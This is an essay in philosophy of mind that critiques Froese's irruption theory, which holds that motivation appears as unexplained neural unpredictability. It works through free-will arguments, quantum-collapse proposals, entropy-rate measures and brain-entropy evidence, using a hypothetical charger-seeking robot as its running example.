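Froese and Taguchi's position commits them to expecting physics to be incomplete in living bodies. A physically incomplete organism would have to be close to what *Agency in Physics* (2020) calls a "supernatural agent", a system that satisfies neither deterministic nor probabilistic physical laws. That paper dismisses the idea because such a system would contradict our current understanding of the world. Quantum chance would not make an organism incomplete in this sense, since quantum theory gives probabilities. Froese and Taguchi must also either let physically identical systems differ in what things mean to them or accept emergent laws that no physicist has found. *From Maps to Metabolism*, which presents Froese's view sympathetically, notes that on the standard physical picture, which of several permitted outcomes occurs is a matter of chance.

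The compatibilist doesn't need to change physics, but has to accept that meaning makes no further difference to what happens once the full physical state is given. If someone feels that their wanting to climb the hill contributes something beyond the physical facts, the compatibilist has to say that the feeling is mistaken. The compatibilist also can't use determinism as a reason to deny that meaning affects what machines do. If a deterministic simulation had whatever organisation makes things matter to a system, that meaning could still be a cause of what it did.

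## Whether chance gives meaning any influence

Even if physics leaves open whether the charger robot turns left or right, what the charger means to the robot may not decide which way it turns. The robot may turn left exactly as often as physics predicts, whatever the charger means to it at the time. Meaning then contributes nothing, because a weighted coin would produce the same turns. Alternatively, the probability of a left turn may depend on what the charger means to the robot. In that case, the physical theory's probability is either wrong or only an average over something the theory leaves out, so physics is incomplete as well as indeterministic.

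Quantum mechanics as it stands offers no way for meaning to have an influence, because it fixes the chances of the outcomes it leaves open, as with the radium atom. Physicists calculate these chances from the wavefunction using the *Born rule*.

### Two meanings, one physical state

Suppose a robot is in full physical state S, and physics gives it a 0.7 chance of turning left, where the charger is. On half of the occasions when the robot is in S, the charger matters to it, and its chance of turning left is 0.9. On the other half, the charger doesn't matter to it, and the chance is 0.5. The overall rate is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, as physics predicts.

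Someone who knows only S has an uncertainty about the turn of

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.881 bits.

For someone who also knows what the charger means to the robot, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits when the chance is 0.9 and 1 bit when it is 0.5, an average of 0.735 bits. Knowing the meaning therefore removes about 0.147 bits of uncertainty (the rounded figures give 0.146). This is I(M;B|S) from the reconstruction above, and it is greater than zero here, as Froese and Taguchi want.

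An observer without access to the meaning sees only a 0.7 probability of a left turn. If the meaning varies independently from one occasion to the next, no statistical test on the turns will reveal that anything besides chance is involved. If the charger instead matters to the robot for long stretches and then stops mattering for long stretches, two left turns in a row would occur 53 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for independent turns at 0.7. An observer who recorded enough turns could detect the excess but not its cause.

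The example works only if S does not fix the meaning, so it requires the same failure of supervenience as the second inequality. If a physical difference always accompanied the difference in meaning, the two kinds of occasion would involve different physical states. The chance of a left turn would be 0.9 in one state and 0.5 in the other, so 0.7 would be wrong for both.

The agreement with physics also holds only if the two meanings are equally frequent. If the charger mattered three times out of four, the rate of left turns would rise to 0.8, and the physicist's count would no longer match the prediction. If the charger mattered to the robot all morning, it would have to stop mattering in the afternoon to keep the rate at 0.7.

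### Popper's complaint about chance

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a similar difficulty about free will. He argued at length for indeterminism, then added an afterword to the same book titled "Indeterminism Is Not Enough". Frederick (2010) explains in *Popper and Free Will* that Popper objected that probabilistic laws fix how often each type of event occurs in a long run of similar occasions. An agent who could choose only within those laws would have to choose each option as often as the laws required. Popper thought this freedom too narrow and concluded that a free agent must be able to interfere even with indeterministic laws.

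Popper thus accepted that physics is incomplete, and he thought science had a precedent for this. Newton's mechanics did not cover electricity and magnetism, and Maxwell failed to reduce them to mechanics, so things outside mechanics could interfere with mechanical processes. But physicists found the laws of electromagnetism and added them to physics. If mental influences were regular enough to serve an agent's purposes, physicists might be able to find laws for them and add those too. Physics would then no longer have this gap, and the new laws would be the kind of emergent laws that strong emergentists expect.

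Popper also doubted that quantum chance resembles a decision. The physicist Arthur Compton had suggested that the nervous system might amplify microscopic quantum events into movements, and had designed a device in which a single quantum jump either sets off an explosion or destroys the relay needed to set it off. In a passage that the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Popper replied that tossing a penny would do just as well. He allowed that the device might be a fair model of a snap decision by a driver or pilot who has no time to think. But he wanted to understand rational behaviour, which he thought required something intermediate between perfect chance and perfect determinism.

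Popper proposed that theories, aims and arguments exert "plastic control" over what people do, guiding them without compelling them. A composer partway through a piece, for instance, works within the structure of the music so far, but that structure doesn't determine the next bar. Frederick objects that if the arguments leave it undetermined whether the agent will follow them, it still seems to be a matter of chance that the agent does.

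### The luck objection

In the free-will debate, philosophers call this difficulty the luck objection. In a passage Frederick quotes, R. E. Hobart compares an uncaused act of will to a man's legs suddenly carrying him off where he did not prefer to go. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, put the objection in terms of reasons. If an agent did one thing but could have done another in exactly the same situation, no reason can explain why the agent did the one *rather than* the other. For example, someone who likes both vanilla and chocolate ice cream has a reason for taking vanilla, but that reason doesn't explain why they didn't take chocolate.

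Peter van Inwagen's "replay argument" illustrates the same difficulty. In it, God repeatedly returns the world to its state just before the robot turned and lets events run again. If the robot turns left in about 700 of a thousand replays, the original turn looks like the outcome of a chance process that happened to take place inside the robot.

Adding a non-physical influence of meaning does not fully answer the argument. If each replay restores the meaning along with the physical state, the robot that the charger matters to turns left in about 900 replays out of 1,000. The meaning helps explain why it turns left, but the other 100 replays still differ from these by luck. Of the original 0.881 bits of uncertainty, 0.735 remain. Luck would disappear only if the meaning completely determined the turn, and the robot would then be under a strict psychological law, with one possible future given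 all the facts. So people who turn to indeterminism to secure an influence for meaning may find that increasing this influence reduces the openness.

### Chance proposes, the agent selects

In two-stage models of free will, chance only supplies possible actions, and the agent then selects among them for reasons. Popper came to favour a view of this kind late in life. He recognised that his penny-tossing objection had wrongly treated the decision as the random event, when it could instead be the selection from a repertoire of random events.

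Through selection, the charger robot's preference can raise its chance of success without changing the odds of any random event. Suppose a random process proposes three routes, each with an independent 0.5 chance of leading to the charger. If the charger doesn't matter to the robot, it takes the first route proposed and reaches the charger with probability 0.5. If the charger does matter, the robot takes a route that leads there whenever at least one of the three does, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)³ = 0.875.

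This avoids any conflict with the probabilities of physics, but only because the selection follows from the robot's preferences, which are stored in its memory. The memory is part of the full physical state, so anyone who knows that state can already work out the figure of 0.875. A compatibilist can accept all of the model's explanation of how reasons can make use of chance. The model doesn't show that meaning adds anything to what the physical facts settle. If the selection were itself undetermined, the luck objection would apply to it.

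Frederick develops Popper's view using Popper's theory of *propensities*, which are real tendencies in a situation. Probabilities measure how strong these tendencies are. As a person deliberates, each option they eliminate changes the probabilities of their possible decisions, and the eventual decision changes the probabilities of their movements. Someone who decides to cancel a subscription becomes much more likely to dial the organisation's number, though they might still misdial or not bother. Because propensities are fairly stable, people remain predictable enough for others to deal with them, which answers Bertrand Russell's worry that undetermined agents would make social life impossible.

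But deliberation also changes what happens in the brain. If the changes in the brain account for the new probabilities, then physics already covers Frederick's propensities. If they do not, the movements must depart from the probabilities physics assigns to them. Frederick remarks that one could translate Popper's dualism into physicalist terms by identifying mental events with physical ones. Doing so would mean accepting the first alternative.

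### Projective simulation

Briegel, whose model of a free artificial agent came up earlier, and the philosopher Thomas Müller think a working model can defeat the replay argument. In *projective simulation*, an agent's memory is a network of "clips", which are short fragments of past experience. A perception activates one clip, which then activates a neighbouring clip with a probability that depends on the strength of the connection between them. This random walk through memory continues until it reaches a clip that triggers a movement.

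If the movement brings a reward, the agent strengthens every connection along the path that led to it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the clip "low battery" connects to "charger" and to "door", each with a weight of 1, so either clip is equally likely to come next. If each rewarded trip to the charger adds 1 to that connection's weight, the chance that "charger" comes next rises to 2/3 after one reward and 3/4 after two. The agent can also alter clips at random and create new ones, so it can rehearse episodes that never happened.

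In projective simulation, randomness acts on a robot's memory, where it generates options before the robot moves. Randomness in the motors would make the robot twitch. Briegel and Müller compare the randomness in memory to a mind wandering from a child's birthday party to a friend's broken leg, and then to the family's finances. Such wandering can help a person escape an unproductive line of thought.

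Briegel and Müller give three replies to the replay argument. One is that the agent's action comes from many small steps, whose probabilities reflect its past actions and their results, rather than from a single probability attached to the agent as a whole. They admit that in the simplest case one could multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths to get a table of the chance of each action for each perception. But the agent doesn't act by picking at random from such a table, so they think the table leaves out the process that makes the action the agent's own. They also reply that the agent's behaviour makes sense, since it will almost certainly do whatever a compelling situation requires.

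Briegel and Müller's remaining reply is that a replay is not well defined for a creature that constantly interacts with its environment, because a cosmic ray might strike it in one replay and not in another. This reply is weaker than their others, because they allow that one could also describe the state of the whole universe. A replay, as defined at the start, restores the full physical state, including the environment.

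Nothing explains why a given step went one way and not the other, as Briegel and Müller accept, but the first two replies still make a good case for crediting the action to the agent. They don't show that meaning has an influence beyond physics, because the strengths of the connections are physical facts about the agent's memory. These strengths, together with the perception and the surroundings, fix the chance of each movement.

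The model also probably doesn't need real chance. Briegel and Müller say the agent would behave similarly "in most situations" if a pseudorandom number generator chose the steps, and they present this as something they can offer a compatibilist. They leave open how to design a test that distinguishes the two kinds of agent. An opponent who worked out the generator's starting value could exploit it, just as people have broken encryption systems that relied on such generators. Without such an opponent, the agent would learn as well with a pseudorandom generator as with real chance.

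Briegel and Müller nevertheless regard the undetermined random walk as essential to the agent, and any deterministic process beneath it as only accidentally related to the agent's development. But a photon's path at a half-silvered mirror is no more related to the agent's history than a pseudorandom number is. That history is stored in the strengths of the agent's connections, which are the same whichever source supplies the random steps.

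### An interface through gaps in physical law

Other proposals give quantum events a mental source. Froese and colleagues draw on the physicist Karl Svozil's analysis of what such an influence would require. In *Locating possible sources of physical indeterminism* (2014), Svozil borrows the idea of a *gap* from the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank. At a gap, the laws of nature allow several outcomes but don't determine which will occur, so something beyond the laws could choose one without breaking them.

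Svozil compares this to a computer game. The program computes everything in the game world except the player's inputs. A character who lived in the game and studied its laws would find no cause for those inputs, although they come from a player with plans. The controller is the *interface* between the game and the player's world. The analogy shows that such an arrangement is coherent, but not that it exists in our world. The player is also a physical being, so the analogy doesn't require an outside influence to be non-physical.

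Gaps alone would not be enough, because pure chance could fill them. Svozil says an influence counts as an intention only if it is systematic and follows a plan. But he also argues that nobody inside the universe could tell such an influence from chance, because the signals that cross the interface must be unpredictable to anyone inside. *Quantum randomness is chimeric* (Svozil, 2021) likewise describes gaps as necessary but not sufficient for an influence from beyond the universe.

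These two requirements are hard to satisfy together. A player who wants treasure will steer towards it, and a character who kept records would notice that the player's unexplained moves tend to end at treasure. Although the moves would not be fully predictable, they would not look like pure chance. A planned message can look perfectly random if it is encrypted, but the turns of a robot that wants its charger are not encrypted, because anybody can see where the charger is.

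The example of the two meanings has the same problem. The influence of meaning stayed hidden there because S, which includes the battery level and the charger's position, was the same on every occasion. So a lower battery cannot explain why the charger mattered on one occasion and not on another. The robot's present physical needs are among the physical facts, so whatever meaning adds to those facts cannot be a response to those needs. Yet the enactive account explains meaning by such needs.

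Svozil considers several places where the gaps might be. One comes from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1873 described a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountain, where an immeasurably small push could send it down either side. Svozil answers that no real rock balances perfectly, and that collisions with air molecules would tip it. Another is a half-silvered mirror, which lets a photon through or reflects it with equal probability. But a second mirror can recombine the two paths and restore the photon's original state, so nothing irreversible happened at the first one. A third is the moment when an excited atom emits light.

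In the quantum cases, Svozil attributes the apparent randomness to measurement, and he doubts that measurement is ever truly irreversible. Quantum states evolve one-to-one, so different earlier states lead to different later states. A collapse would turn many earlier states into one later state, and no sequence of one-to-one steps can do that. Svozil suspects that measurements look random only because nobody can keep track of all the particles in the apparatus. He therefore doubts that nature contains the gaps his interface would need.

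### Consciousness and collapse

In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), the philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen start from the opposite assumption, that collapses really happen. On the textbook picture, a particle can be in a *superposition* of two places until somebody measures its position. The wavefunction then collapses, and the particle turns up in one of them. The textbook picture doesn't make clear what counts as a measurement. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested in 1961 that consciousness causes the collapse, and Chalmers and McQueen try to turn this suggestion into a precise theory. They say they are exploring the idea, not endorsing it.

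In their theory, consciousness resists superposition. When a detector registers a particle that is in two places at once, the detector enters a superposition too. When a person looks at the detector, the superposition spreads to the eye and then to the early visual areas of the brain. It collapses when it reaches the brain processes that accompany conscious experience, and the brain, the detector and the particle all take on definite states, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives.

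A simple version of the theory fails because of the *quantum Zeno effect*, in which frequent measurement of a quantity prevents it from changing. A quantum system can pass from one definite state to another only through superpositions of the two. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, it could never change, so a person who fell asleep would never wake up. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) describes the same difficulty. Chalmers and McQueen avoid it by allowing unstable superpositions of conscious states, which collapse over time, and faster when the states differ more. They measure this difference using integrated information theory, which derives the structure of an experience from the causal organisation of the system that has it.

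Consciousness then affects behaviour. If a person's experience collapses to red rather than blue, the person will tend to say "red". If it collapses to choosing to raise the left hand rather than the right, the left hand goes up. But the Born rule sets the odds of each outcome. Chalmers and McQueen consider the objection that this gives consciousness only a "dice-rolling role", and they concede most of it. People would behave the same way if some purely physical property triggered collapse, and a classical computer with a pseudorandom number generator could reproduce these patterns of behaviour.

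They reply that consciousness is still the cause in the actual world, and may explain why people behave in any definite way at all. This is a reasonable answer for those who think causes *produce* their effects. On the theory, the hand would remain in a superposition of up and down without consciousness or something else to trigger collapse. But consciousness doesn't make the hand any more likely to do what the person has most reason to do. Froese and Taguchi want meaning to affect which action happens, and a collapse that always obeys the Born rule doesn't give meaning that influence.

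Chalmers and McQueen mention a stronger alternative. Perception might obey the Born rule, which would explain why quantum experiments have the results they do, while the experience of acting might make intelligent choices more likely than the rule allows. This would be a real case of the shift from 0.7 to 0.9. They don't find it especially attractive, because it loses the simplicity of quantum mechanics, but they think current evidence doesn't rule it out and that suitable experiments might disconfirm it.

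The physicist Henry Stapp proposes a different theory, in which the mind chooses which question to put to nature, meaning which observable quantity will take a definite value. The probability of each answer then follows the Born rule. The choice of question can still affect behaviour, because the quantity that becomes definite influences what can happen next, and repeating a question can keep a system in the same state, which is called the Zeno effect. Stapp treats the choice as a process in addition to collapse and the Schrödinger equation, so his theory also makes physics incomplete, even though the answers still follow the Born rule.

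### From a microscopic event to a movement

Each of these proposals requires that a microscopic event be able to affect the movement of a limb or a motor. Much quantum randomness has no noticeable effect at larger scales. The photons in a laser beam come from undetermined events, as Briegel and Müller point out, but there are so many of them that the beam's brightness is practically constant. A Geiger counter, by contrast, turns a single atomic decay into an audible click, and some online casinos use a photon at a half-silvered mirror to decide which cards a player receives. An engineer could easily connect such a device to a robot's motors.

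Whether such amplification affects decisions in living bodies is an empirical question. Froese and colleagues say that quantum indeterminacy could conceivably grow across all the scales of an organism. They quote the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who describes agency as a situation where the usual separation between scales breaks down. Briegel and Müller add that indeterminism can reach a brain from outside even if its neurons behave regularly, for example when someone hears a Geiger counter click.

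Amplifying a microscopic chance event doesn't change its probabilities. If the event has a 0.7 chance of going one way, and a robot turns left whenever it does, the robot will turn left about seven times in ten. Amplification therefore lets chance affect behaviour, but meaning would influence chance only if it biased the microscopic events themselves.

The bias could be small. Suppose a movement depends on the majority among 10,000 independent events, each with an even chance of favouring left. If meaning raised each chance from 0.50 to 0.51, the expected number of events favouring left would rise from 5,000 to 5,100, about two standard deviations, and the robot would go left about 98 per cent of the time. A mental influence could therefore nearly determine the movement while barely changing the probability of any single event. But someone who recorded all the events could detect it, because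 over 100 decisions with the same bias, the excess would reach 20 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance.

The best-known physical objection to quantum theories of the mind is that superpositions in the brain would not last long enough to play a part in thought. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, it becomes entangled with them, and interference between the parts of its superposition becomes practically impossible to observe. This process is called *decoherence*. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in the brain would decohere within about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire.

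Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They calculated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose locate quantum computation. That is still less time than a neuron takes to fire, though they suggested ways a living cell might extend it. The dispute matters a great deal to Penrose and Hameroff's theory, in which collapse gives rise to consciousness rather than consciousness causing collapse.

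Decoherence matters less to proposals that need only an open outcome. It removes interference, but it doesn't select one of the possible results or make the result predictable. A Geiger counter in a warm room, for example, still registers unpredictable decays. Chalmers and McQueen's theory requires only that superpositions reach the brain processes that go with consciousness. They don't claim that the brain maintains coherent quantum states or performs quantum computations.

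Surviving decoherence still doesn't help with the dilemma. A quantum device in the charger robot could deliver undetermined bits without any delicate state lasting longer than the measurement. But the manufacturer would treat it as a fault if the probabilities of the bits varied with what mattered to the robot.

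## Irruption theory: meaning as a source of measurable unpredictability

In 2019 Froese and Taguchi argued that meaning can affect behaviour only if physics leaves some of that behaviour open, but their argument gave neuroscientists little to measure. Froese developed irruption theory to try to fill that gap. Its main claim is that when an agent does something because it matters to the agent, its bodily activity becomes harder to predict from physical measurements. He calls this change an *irruption*, from the Latin for a sudden breaking in.

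### Three axioms and a working hypothesis

Froese starts from three axioms. The axiom of *motivational efficacy* is that an agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour. The other two, introduced earlier, are *incomplete materiality* (nobody can measure how motivations make that difference) and *underdetermined materiality* (the material basis does not fix the behaviour). "Motivation" covers any reason for acting, including goals, feelings, beliefs and values, so it plays the role that meaning played for the charger robot.

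Froese takes the first axiom from experience and the second from physiology. A physiologist examining a man stretching his back finds cells and currents but never a desire, however closely she looks. The two axioms seem to conflict because a cause that never appears in any measurement doesn't seem to be a cause, but Froese thinks they conflict only if determinism is true. If the material basis determined everything, the physiologist's failure to find the desire would be good evidence that the desire did nothing. The third axiom removes the conflict by denying that the material basis determines everything.

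The three axioms don't imply that motivated behaviour is any less predictable than other behaviour, so Froese adds a working hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. He reasons that measurements can't show that a motivation caused a change, so its effect can appear in the data only as unexplained change. Recordings from the brain and body should then become less predictable, and harder to compress, as the agent becomes more involved.

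This step is questionable, because motivation might instead make behaviour more regular, as it did for the imagined robot that turned towards its charger with probability 0.9 when the charger mattered and 0.5 when it didn't. To fit the working hypothesis, we have to swap the two probabilities. Knowing the meaning still removes 0.147 bits of uncertainty about the turn, but the robot now reaches the charger less reliably when the charger matters. So Froese also needs to explain how unpredictability could help an agent get what it wants.

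One of the journal's referees made a similar point in 2023, writing that if motivations caused irruptions, irruptions would be correlated with motivations and so should not be random. Froese replied that they look random only to someone who predicts them from past measurements of the body, and that they do coincide with moments when the agent is more involved. Motivation would then affect when the noise occurs and how much there is, but not its direction. In the article itself, he says that irruptions can loosen the organisation of current behaviour but cannot force the next behaviour to form.

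The same referee could not tell whether Froese was defending Cartesian dualism or plain randomness. Froese answered that he meant neither, because motivations and matter are "not one and not two". This leaves open whether motivations supervene on the physical state. If they do, the extra noise would follow an emergent physical law. Another referee asked how consciousness affects behaviour, even if there is room for it to do so. Froese said he believed that no such explanation is possible in principle, because it would have to cross between two domains that cannot be reduced to each other.

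### Entropy rate

Froese and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of predictability as a rise in *entropy rate*. The entropy rate of a signal is the uncertainty, in bits per reading, that remains about the next reading for someone who knows all the earlier ones. For a signal X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, it is the value that

H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

approaches as n grows. This differs from the plain entropy of the readings, which ignores their order. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus*, a review of measures used with electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), likewise separates a family based on Shannon entropy from one based on conditional entropy.

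Suppose a researcher records a voltage 17 times and writes 1 when it is above a chosen level and 0 otherwise:

0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0

There are nine zeros and eight ones, so the plain entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. To estimate the entropy rate, she counts what follows each symbol. Eight of the zeros have a successor, which is a 1 six times and a 0 twice. The eight ones are followed by a 0 six times and by a 1 twice. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is

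−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

But the sequence repeats the block 01001101. Anyone who looks back five readings can predict the next one every time, so if the pattern continues, the true entropy rate is zero. The researcher overestimated it because she looked back only one reading. Looking back further requires much more data. In 17 coin tosses, most strings of five that appear do so only once, so the tosses would seem predictable to someone who looked back that far.

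Compression also gives an estimate of the entropy rate, which is the lowest average number of bits per reading to which any lossless code can shorten a long recording. Neuroscientists often compress EEG with Lempel–Ziv programs, which search for repeated strings of any length. These programs too can miss a regularity, because a signal computed by a sufficiently complicated rule will hardly compress even though the rule determines every reading.

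### How noise could serve an agent's ends

Froese thinks irruptions must be extremely small at their source, because somebody would presumably have noticed larger ones. His *scalability thesis* is that the living body amplifies them. It might do so through chaos, or by staying near a critical point where a small disturbance occasionally spreads through the whole system.

Froese's *attunement thesis* is that the body responds appropriately to an irruption. The irruption disrupts what the body is doing, and the body's habits and surroundings determine what it does next. Froese compares this to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's explanation of adaptation by "breaks". Whenever one of a system's essential variables leaves its safe range, the system changes its own wiring arbitrarily, and it keeps doing so until it finds a stable arrangement. Ashby built a machine that did this in the 1940s, called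 the homeostat, and set its switches using a printed table of random numbers.

Froese's main models are *self-optimising* networks. Each unit in such a network is in state +1 or −1, and the weight on each connection specifies how strongly two units should agree. The network's *energy* is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two connected units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all connected pairs. Lower energy means better coordination. The units update one at a time, each adopting the state that the weighted sum of its neighbours favours, until none of them changes.

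In a row of four units joined by weights of 3, 1 and 3, the energy is −7 when all four units have the same value. If the first pair is +1 and the second pair is −1, the energy is −5, but the network is stuck because each unit's strong connection outweighs the weak one in the middle. If a program resets all four units at random and lets them settle again, they have an even chance of reaching −7.

The full model adds learning. Each time the network settles, the program slightly adjusts every weight to favour the current states, following the rule that neurons that fire together wire together. In the four-unit network this would give no systematic advantage, because the good and mediocre arrangements turn up equally often. In larger networks, more of the random starting points tend to lead to the better arrangements, and different arrangements have parts in common. Over many resets, the network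 increasingly settles into well-coordinated states, including some it had never reached before. Froese proposes that irruptions play the same role in living things as the resets do in the model.

A referee objected that computers are "not underdetermined almost by definition", so it was unclear what these models could contribute. Froese replied that the models are thought experiments about the effects of noise, for which it doesn't matter whether the noise has a deterministic source. That is a fair defence of the attunement thesis. But if pseudorandom resets help just as much, the benefit gives us no reason to think an organism's noise has an unusual source. Froese also mentions versions of the model that produce their own resets through self-organised criticality, in which ordinary dynamics plays the role he assigns to motivation.

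Attunement also limits what a motivation can do. The bodies of a thirsty animal and a hungry one may both become noisier, and because of their bodies' histories, one then goes to the stream and the other to the berries. Froese accepts that agents have no direct control over which action their bodies select. On this account, being motivated makes a difference in its own right, but whether the animal wants water or food seems to make a difference through physical attunement. Froese rejected this kind of explanation when compatibilists offered it.

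### Absorption

In *Irruption and Absorption* (2024), Froese extends the theory to the body's influence on experience. He treats the mind as a "black box" that is coupled to the body but whose inner workings no physical measurement can reach. Measurable differences increase when the mind affects the body and decrease when the body affects the mind, because in the latter case the physical process unpredictably loses some of its usual power to cause further physical differences. He calls this loss *absorption* and expects it to appear as redundancy, which makes a recording easier to compress.

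The theory predicts that the activity of different parts of the body will vary together less during irruption and more during absorption. Because one piece of tissue can't do both at once, Froese predicts that action and perception will mostly occur in different parts of the nervous system or at different times in the same part. He points out that motor and sensory areas of the brain are largely separate and that many neural processes are rhythmic. Both facts were already well known, and the separation also has a simpler explanation, since motor areas have to connect to muscles and sensory areas to sense organs.

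Irruption theory has a more distinctive application to skilled performers who "choke" when they start to monitor their own movements. Froese expects their movements to become less fluid and less varied while their awareness increases, as absorption takes over from irruption.

Absorption makes the theory harder to test, though. In 2023 Froese cited the association between consciousness and high neural entropy as support for irruption. A year later he held that experience itself should reduce the diversity of neural activity, and suggested that earlier researchers may have attributed an effect of agency to awareness. Unless researchers specify in advance which process should dominate, where and when, the theory can explain a rise in entropy as irruption and a fall as absorption.

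One referee of the 2024 article called its approach a "rather transparent end-run" around the science in cognitive science, and complained that it had no toy model or information-theoretic formalisation. Froese conceded that it had no model, but said that at least three groups he knew of were working on one and that the mathematics was under way. He denied ignoring naturalism. He considers physicalism valid but incomplete, and thinks the incompleteness should be detectable as a change in the lower bound on the uncertainty of physiological events.

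In *Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable* (2026), he argues that cognitive neuroscience has a measurement problem, because intentions help to produce behaviour but nobody can reduce them to quantities of neural activity without losing their purposive character. In *ECSU updates (April 2026)*, his research unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) describes the article as the most formally developed account of the theory so far.

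### The participation criterion

Froese, Georgii Karelin and Takashi Ikegami turned the demand behind the theory into a test for any theory of goals. Their *participation criterion* requires that goal-directed behaviour be distinguishable by measurement, at least in principle, from behaviour that is not goal-directed. They also require that the difference not rest on physiological factors that already have a sufficient explanation in their own terms.

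The first demand is easy to meet. Sid, the man who climbs a hill because he wants to, has different brain activity from someone pushed up it by a gale. The second demand excludes most theories, because it rules out identifying Sid's goal with that brain activity. It assumes Kim's exclusion principle, so the criterion mostly restates Froese's disagreement with compatibilists rather than settling it. The criterion is also consistent with the axiom of incomplete materiality, since the axiom rules out only measuring *how* motivations act, while the criterion requires that somebody could measure *that* they do.

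Froese and colleagues apply the criterion to two accounts that ground goals in thermodynamics. The first is Rod Swenson's law of maximum entropy production, according to which a system takes whichever path dissipates energy fastest, given its constraints. Entropy here means thermodynamic entropy, not the unpredictability of a signal. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below organises itself into rolling currents called Bénard cells, which carry heat upwards faster than the still liquid did. Swenson sees the same tendency in living things.

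However, an animal that dissipated its energy as fast as possible would soon die. Swenson recognises that living things hold back from the nearest source of dissipation to reach others further away, and he makes this their distinguishing feature. Froese and colleagues reply that the law operates only on what is available here and now, so it can't explain how such restraint arose. They also object that if the goal of every system is just to produce entropy, the physics of dissipation is the whole explanation, and calling the result a goal adds nothing.

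Terrence Deacon's *autogen* is a hypothetical molecular system that comes closer to life. Its molecules catalyse one another's formation and produce the pieces of a shell. The shell assembles around the molecules, keeping them together and halting the reaction before the ingredients run out. If the shell breaks, the process can start again. Deacon regards the system's disposition to preserve and restore itself as directed at an end.

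Froese and colleagues think the autogen fails for the same reason as Swenson's law, because chemistry completely specifies what the autogen does. Deacon himself says that absences, which for him include ends, don't do physical work. Froese and colleagues also object that an autogen left alone becomes inert, whereas organisms initiate behaviour, though Deacon deliberately left that ability out to keep the model simple.

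They claim that irruption theory passes, because the noise it predicts depends on the presence of a goal and has no physiological source. They speculate that such noise might have helped early living things slow their own dissipation by making their energy use less efficient. They also accept that the efficacy of ends should be a "hypothesis of last resort", a phrase they adapt from the astronomer Carl Sagan's work on detecting life with a spacecraft. Researchers should invoke it only for measurable differences whose immediate physiological cause is absent or so far unobserved.

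### Evidence from brains

Much of the evidence Froese cites comes from research on the "entropic brain", neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris's hypothesis linking levels of consciousness to levels of neural entropy. Entropy is lower in dreamless sleep than in waking life and higher under psychedelic drugs. *The entropic brain today* describes EEG recordings from 28 healthy volunteers who took 25 milligrams of psilocybin. Their brain entropy peaked about two hours after the dose, when subjective effects were also strongest. A placebo dose of 1 milligram did not raise it.

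Big Think's *Consciousness may be more than the brain’s output* explains that Carhart-Harris maps overall levels of entropy onto states of consciousness, while Froese regards brief spikes of entropy as possible signs that consciousness is acting on the brain. The psilocybin result bears on Froese's idea only if people are more motivated when they are more conscious. Froese assumes that a person's level of consciousness sets a lower bound on their motivational involvement, but a volunteer may have an overwhelming experience without trying to do anything.

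Studies of tasks are more relevant. In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, Froese, Chen Lam Loh and Finda Putri cite work in which every cognitive task raised the brain's entropy production above its resting level, especially tasks that involved motor coordination, or reward and decisions. Froese also draws on Aaron Schurger's research into voluntary movement. When people choose when to move, a slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential precedes the movement on average. Schurger thinks that random fluctuations help push this activity over a threshold, whereas many scientists took the build-up to show that the brain decides before the person does. He and his colleagues asked what would make such a noisy trigger the agent's own. Froese answers that the agent's involvement is the source of the extra noise. So far this is an interpretation of Schurger's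 findings, which are equally compatible with ordinary neural noise.

Froese, Loh and Putri also predict that when two people's brains are recorded at the same time, synchrony between them will vary over time with each person's subjective involvement, and that greater involvement will reduce it on average. Most researchers in this field expect synchrony to increase as the people engage more closely. Froese and his co-authors illustrate their idea with a simulation of two "brains", each made of ten coupled oscillators. When the oscillators' natural frequencies came from a narrow range (39 to 41), the average correlation between the brains over 1,000 runs was 0.32. When the range was wider (30 to 50), it was 0.045.

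In the simulation, oscillators with more varied frequencies synchronise less, as anyone familiar with such models would expect. The model assumes that involvement widens the range of frequencies. The article calls the model a minimal proof of concept and reports no new recordings from people.

Direct tests have been slow to follow. OIST's *Tom Froese*, a profile of the research programme as of 2026, lists among its "results so far" that subjective involvement may push brains towards brief desynchronisation, but it cites the 2024 article with the simulation. The unit has built a touch-based device through which two people can interact while researchers record 64 channels of EEG from each. According to the profile, correlated changes in the strength of the two brains' rhythms appear to matter in joint engagement, rather than alignment of their phases. This would be a finding about coupling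 between brains, and would leave open whether motivation increases physical underdetermination. The profile describes no experiment that varied people's motivation and then checked whether physiology could account for the resulting entropy.

### What a rise in entropy can show

Entropy in neural tissue has many ordinary causes. In *The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics*, researchers gave the drug to cortical circuits growing in a dish. The average log-transformed entropy of the neurons' firing rose from −2.57 to −2.29, then returned to −2.58 after they washed the drug out. The effect was small (about a third of a standard deviation) but statistically very clear. The circuits had no body and no task, and a chemical caused the change. Froese could reply that living cells have simple motivations of their own, but then it would be hard to find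 living tissue to serve as an unmotivated control.

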